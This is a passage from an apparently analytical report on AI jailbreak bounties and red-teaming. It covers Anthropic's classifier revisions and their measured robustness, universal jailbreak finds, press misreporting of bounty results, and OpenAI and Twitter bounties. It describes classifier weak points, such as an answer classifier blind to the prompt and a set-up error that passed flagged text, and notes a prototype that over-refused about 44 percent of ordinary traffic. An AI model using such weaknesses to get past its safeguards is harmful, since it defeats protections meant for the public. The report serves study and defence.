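The safeguards make some other bounty work harder. Anthropic lists bug bounties, along with hacking and penetration testing, among the high-risk activities it expects to block in Fable 5 until it can better identify legitimate users. Someone looking for flaws in another company's website may therefore get the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Moussouris complains that defenders in general face a similar problem, and thinks most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5.

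### From assurance to alarm

Accounts of the bounty result changed as news outlets repeated it. Anthropic reported the bounty in its section on cybersecurity and put the total red teaming by all parties at thousands of hours. SecurityWeek's launch coverage accurately said that an external bounty of over 1,000 hours had yielded no universal jailbreaks. CyberScoop later attributed the 1,000 hours to internal and external red teams and extended the result to biology. Its readers would think the 1,000 hours covered more subjects than they did, and would not know that they came from a bounty.

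*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) also uses the word "jailbroken" without distinguishing a narrow jailbreak from a universal one. Someone who had read only that Anthropic's bounty found no jailbreaks would naturally take the headline as proof that the company had been wrong or dishonest, even though the headline and the bounty result are compatible.

A single find can outweigh a long search that found nothing. Three days after Anthropic announced its result, the government acted on a report of one jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. But it's hard to say how much the jailbreak itself mattered. Pliny's public claim got a rebuttal from a spokesperson, whereas Amazon's private report led to an export order within about a day. Officials may have taken Amazon's report more seriously because it came from a large company with a stake in Anthropic's success.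 They may also have been influenced by the other companies' calls, the suspicion about China or their poor relations with Anthropic.

The bounty result might have made the alarm worse. An official who took it to mean that Fable 5 was almost unbreakable would have been more shocked by Amazon's report than one who expected some failures. There is no public evidence of what officials believed before the call, so this is only a possibility. Many security professionals had the opposite reaction to the model. According to the open letter, they joked on launch day about how much the safeguards blocked.

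Anthropic has since changed the wording of its assurance. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, it says it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means CJS-4, this is a different claim from the one in June, because a universal jailbreak that gave attackers little new ability would not be critical, while an unusually dangerous narrow one could be. The new wording is closer to what people want to know, which is whether anyone can use the model to do serious damage. But it would still be true if hunters had found a dozen high-severity jailbreaks.

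## Developers' own records: what changed after reports came in

A developer can respond to an outside report by fixing one flaw, redesigning a safeguard, changing its plans for a release, or moving staff and money. Fixes are the easiest to trace to a report, because larger changes usually have several causes and outsiders mostly know about the ones the developer chooses to mention.

Anthropic has published a lot about how its safeguard classifiers changed between 2024 and 2026, so its records are the best place to look for larger effects.

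### The first revision of Anthropic's classifiers

The prototype in Anthropic's 2024 bounty had two classifiers, one for users' prompts and one for the model's answers. Its worst fault was that it would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic could find this without bounty hunters by measuring refusals on ordinary conversations.

To reduce refusals, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of harmless topics they used to train the classifiers and reset the thresholds for blocking. They also built the new classifiers from a smaller model, so they needed less compute to run. The revised system refused about 1.74 percent of traffic with a list of forbidden topics like the one in the bounty, and it stopped more of the bounty hunters' old prompts than the prototype had.

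The hunters' main contribution to this revision was therefore a set of test cases. Anthropic could make the system much less strict and check that the old attacks still failed. That check is useful but limited because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new system.

One report revealed a flaw that staff had apparently missed, the set-up error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. The error was much more like an ordinary software bug than a jailbreak, because it had a definite cause that an engineer could remove. In a later paper on the classifiers, Anthropic's researchers listed reliable infrastructure as a security requirement and recommended testing the whole system end to end.

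### A bounty four days before a release

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) ran another invitation-only bounty on an updated classifier system that it had not yet released. Participants tested the system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could earn up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bounty closed on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Opus 4, and moved the participants to a new bounty on that model's safeguards. Anthropic updated its announcement of the May bounty that day but did not include any results.

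Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the bounty and other red teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all of them. It didn't say how many there were or which ones the bounty found, so this is evidence of several fixes, but it doesn't show how many the bounty prompted.

The safeguards report was part of Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing and releasing models, a model needs stronger protections if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the measures meant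 to satisfy each requirement of the policy. It includes the bounty under several requirements, among them red teaming, monitoring, and having more than one layer of defence.

This is the clearest published link between a bounty and a release decision, but it doesn't show that the bounty changed the decision. If bounty hunters had broken the classifiers easily, Anthropic would have struggled to argue that it had met its standard. But Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged whether it had complied. It interpreted the standard mostly qualitatively, as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and set no number of jailbreaks that would have stopped the release.

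Much of the human testing was also done on older classifiers. Anthropic warned that the ones it planned to deploy might be easier to beat because they were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests. It tested the previous system and the release candidate on attacks that had succeeded in bounty testing of an early version. The previous system blocked 93.1 percent of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3 percent. The share that got through fell by about three-quarters, although Anthropic had had months to study attacks of this kind.

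Anthropic also planned to use the continuing bounty to test its monitoring, the slower software that looks for misuse that the classifiers let through. Bounty hunters are useful for this because Anthropic knows they are trying to break the system. If a hunter reports a jailbreak that the monitoring missed, staff learn that both the classifiers and the monitoring failed.

In the safeguards report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten (73 days a year at the upper end). Outsiders could check this prediction if Anthropic published the dates on which it learned of each such jailbreak and blocked it. Publishing these dates wouldn't reveal any methods.

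Anthropic also promised to check on the bounty, and said it might raise the rewards if universal jailbreaks sold for more than it paid or if too few people took part. It calculated that its top reward of $26,000 was worth $520 an hour to a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak. That rate assumes the tester is certain to succeed.

### Turning reports into training data

Anthropic's safeguards report also describes an experiment on how much a developer can learn from the reports it receives. The experiment used about 16,000 prompts from the testing Sharma and colleagues described, divided into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote many variations on the earlier attacks, and Anthropic trained a classifier on these variations. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and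 evaluating it took another hour or two, although Anthropic said deploying one could take days.

Anthropic's result is relevant to the disagreement over whether developers can fix jailbreaks. In 2023, OpenAI excluded problems with model behaviour from its bounty partly because, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, investigating them required huge amounts of specialist research. Anthropic's result suggests that blocking a jailbreak with a classifier can take much less work, even if changing the model itself remains difficult. It also supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can help a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks.

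The later attacks came from the same testing programme as the earlier ones, so they were probably similar. Anthropic acknowledged that the technique works less well against unfamiliar kinds of attack. The new classifier also raised the rate of false alarms on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Each quick fix may take the developer little effort and still make the product slightly worse for biologists.

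### The redesign of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up paper by Sharma and colleagues, contains the best evidence that testers' discoveries led to a redesign. The researchers first had testers attack a system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, as in the prototype. Testers found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning methods that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions. The system protected the same model that was used in the May 2025 bounty, so some of the vulnerabilities may have come from that bounty.

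The answer classifier had no access to the prompt, so it could miss answers that look harmless until someone reads them with the question. Winners of Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 had also got past the answer classifier, and Sharma and colleagues had promised to use what they learned in later versions. The redesign uses a single "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt. This addresses the weakness itself, whereas a smaller fix might have blocked only the wordings that testers had reported.

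The exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the old pair. The next version therefore checked everything with a classifier that needed less compute and sent only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier. Anthropic made these two changes mainly to reduce computing costs, which it had good reasons to do regardless of what bounty hunters found.

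| System | Queries from testers | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

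The fall in cost is large and fairly certain. The gain in robustness is harder to judge because there were so few finds. At the first system's rate, testers would have made an average of 3.7 high-risk finds in 198,000 queries, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The result for the final version could therefore be partly luck. The three later systems together had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate, which is better evidence that the redesign helped.

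Anthropic changed other things between tests. The systems protected different models, and the last two tests used four new questions. For those two tests, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted reward money towards the most universal attacks, and gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria. Some of these changes should have made the later systems easier to break, so they don't obviously explain the lower rate.

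How much refusals improved depends on which figures are compared. Sharma and colleagues contrast the final version's 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent for the system in their 2025 paper. But the 0.38 percent figure was an estimated increase in refusals, and it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the table, which compares the systems more directly, refusals fell by about a third between the first version and the last, though the final version refuses slightly more than the two before it.

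Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. By the rule of three, this is consistent with an average rate of up to one per about 580 hours.

No bounty participant got the two-stage version to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model, but expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A company that relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated the system's security. Sharma and colleagues also thank the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and FAR.AI for attacking various versions. The bounty clearly contributed to the redesign, but the published record doesn't show how much of the redesign would have happened without it.

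### Bounty results in system cards

Anthropic has also used bounty results as evidence for later models, as in the system card for Claude Fable 5. But when it restored access to that model, it added a classifier in response to Amazon's report, which did not come through the bounty.

OpenAI's biology bounties had a similar target, but the company doesn't appear to have published how many people took part, whether anyone found a universal jailbreak, or what it changed as a result. It doubled the top reward in July 2026, which could mean that nobody had won the smaller prize, or that OpenAI had received good reports and wanted more.

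Sharma and colleagues cite OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe a two-stage safeguard somewhat like Anthropic's. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower one examines them. No public evidence connects this design to bounty reports, and a developer could easily have chosen it to save money.

Early coverage of OpenAI's security bounty focused on the number of flaws found. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported 14 flaws within 24 hours of the launch. That shows hunters responded quickly, but not how much work OpenAI did afterwards.

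### Twitter changed its product first

Twitter's 2021 bias bounty could easily be mistaken for the cause of a change that came before it. In 2020, users complained that the algorithm Twitter used to crop photos for previews favoured white people's faces. Twitter studied the algorithm, found some bias, and by May 2021 was showing photos of standard proportions uncropped on phones. The bounty, which *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* cites as an early example of its kind, didn't open until July.

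The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the algorithm tended to favour faces he had altered to look younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned. Other entrants reported bias against older people and against Arabic script. These findings added to what people knew about the algorithm, but they came after the main product change, which public complaints and Twitter's own study explain much better.

### Reports that led to little

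Some reports produce no change. According to Piao and colleagues, most of the vendors that Boucher and colleagues warned about invisible characters made no fix at the time. A bounty would not obviously have helped, because the vendors already had the report. A bounty pays an outsider to find a flaw, but the company still has to decide that the flaw is worth fixing.

In other cases a company may want to act but lack the information. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, since laws vary by location. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. If a model has three versions and people can reach it in four ways, an engineer may have to try twelve combinations to reproduce the problem, and may reasonably give up before finding the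 right one.

Reports can also go to the wrong place. Longpre and colleagues found that several of OpenAI's reporting channels could cover the same kind of problem. Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty, and sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere. Organisations classify harms differently, so a report that one company can use may need rewriting for another. Eight of the twelve reporting systems in the comparison had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but someone who reports a flaw still can't assume every affected developer will hear about it.

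It is hard to say how common these failures are, because developers have a reason to publicise the reports they acted on and researchers have a reason to publicise the ones developers ignored. A report that led to a routine but adequate fix may not appear in any public record.

### Staff moves and other causes of safety work

Developers also improve their safeguards after tests that involve no bounty. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found blind spots that led to targeted improvements in its filters. The testers also built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was using the result to strengthen its defences. Anthropic got much the same benefits from bounty hunters, so a developer that cancelled its bounty might still get some of them from tests like these.

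In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, its largest known staff change. The move followed incidents in the company's own tests that involved mistakes by the company, and a bounty didn't cause it.

OpenAI's announcement of November 2026 is harder to interpret because the company raised its bounty rewards and announced more internal work at the same time. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum base reward for exceptional flaws has remained $100,000 since 2025, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

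In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was planning its next internal security sprint, in which staff and outside researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would use OpenAI's models to attack its systems. OpenAI had assigned a quarter of its product engineers to an earlier effort, according to India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*. These engineers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to analyse and reproduce reported bugs and develop fixes.

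That earlier effort is the closest these records come to a case of outside reports changing staffing. If many of the bugs came from bounty hunters, the bounty created a lot of work for OpenAI's engineers. But most of them may have come from staff or OpenAI's own models. Pogorelec describes the bounty as a complement to OpenAI's Defense Factory, where engineers use the company's models to find flaws and test repairs, so the company clearly has other sources of bug reports.

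The higher rewards and the new sprint probably share a cause. Hale's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (2026) connects the increase in rewards to growing worry about AI attacks. A company worried about such attacks would want both staff and outsiders to search more for flaws. When OpenAI raised its top reward to $100,000 in March 2025, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* described the increase as part of a plan to "outsource" the discovery of serious flaws, but OpenAI also announced research funding and continuous red teaming. Both times, the higher rewards accompanied other security work, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that companies use bounties to replace it. OpenAI might still have done even more internally without a bounty.

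The timing will also make it hard to measure the effect of the new rewards. Google changed its rewards while its software stayed roughly the same, but OpenAI's staff and Cathedral will be removing flaws while hunters look for them. If valid reports rise by only 10 percent, the rewards may have had little effect, or they may have attracted many more hunters to a product with fewer flaws left.

### What the companies don't publish

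Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. They have logs and repair records that nobody else can see, but they also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic is unusually frank about failures in its papers, including the universal jailbreaks that experts found outside the bounty, but readers can't tell how many reports it rejected or took months to deal with.

The staff numbers are also hard to interpret without budgets. Moving 150 engineers for a year is a much larger commitment than moving them for two weeks. The engineers came from product work, so the total number of employees may not have changed.

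Comparisons with other companies can't make up for the missing records, because companies that already care about safety are probably more likely to offer a bounty. For example, Anthropic set up its bounty to help meet its rules for Claude Opus 4, which called for red teaming, monitoring and quick repairs. Anthropic probably did more safety work than a developer with neither such rules nor a bounty, but the rules could explain the difference even if the bounty had no effect.
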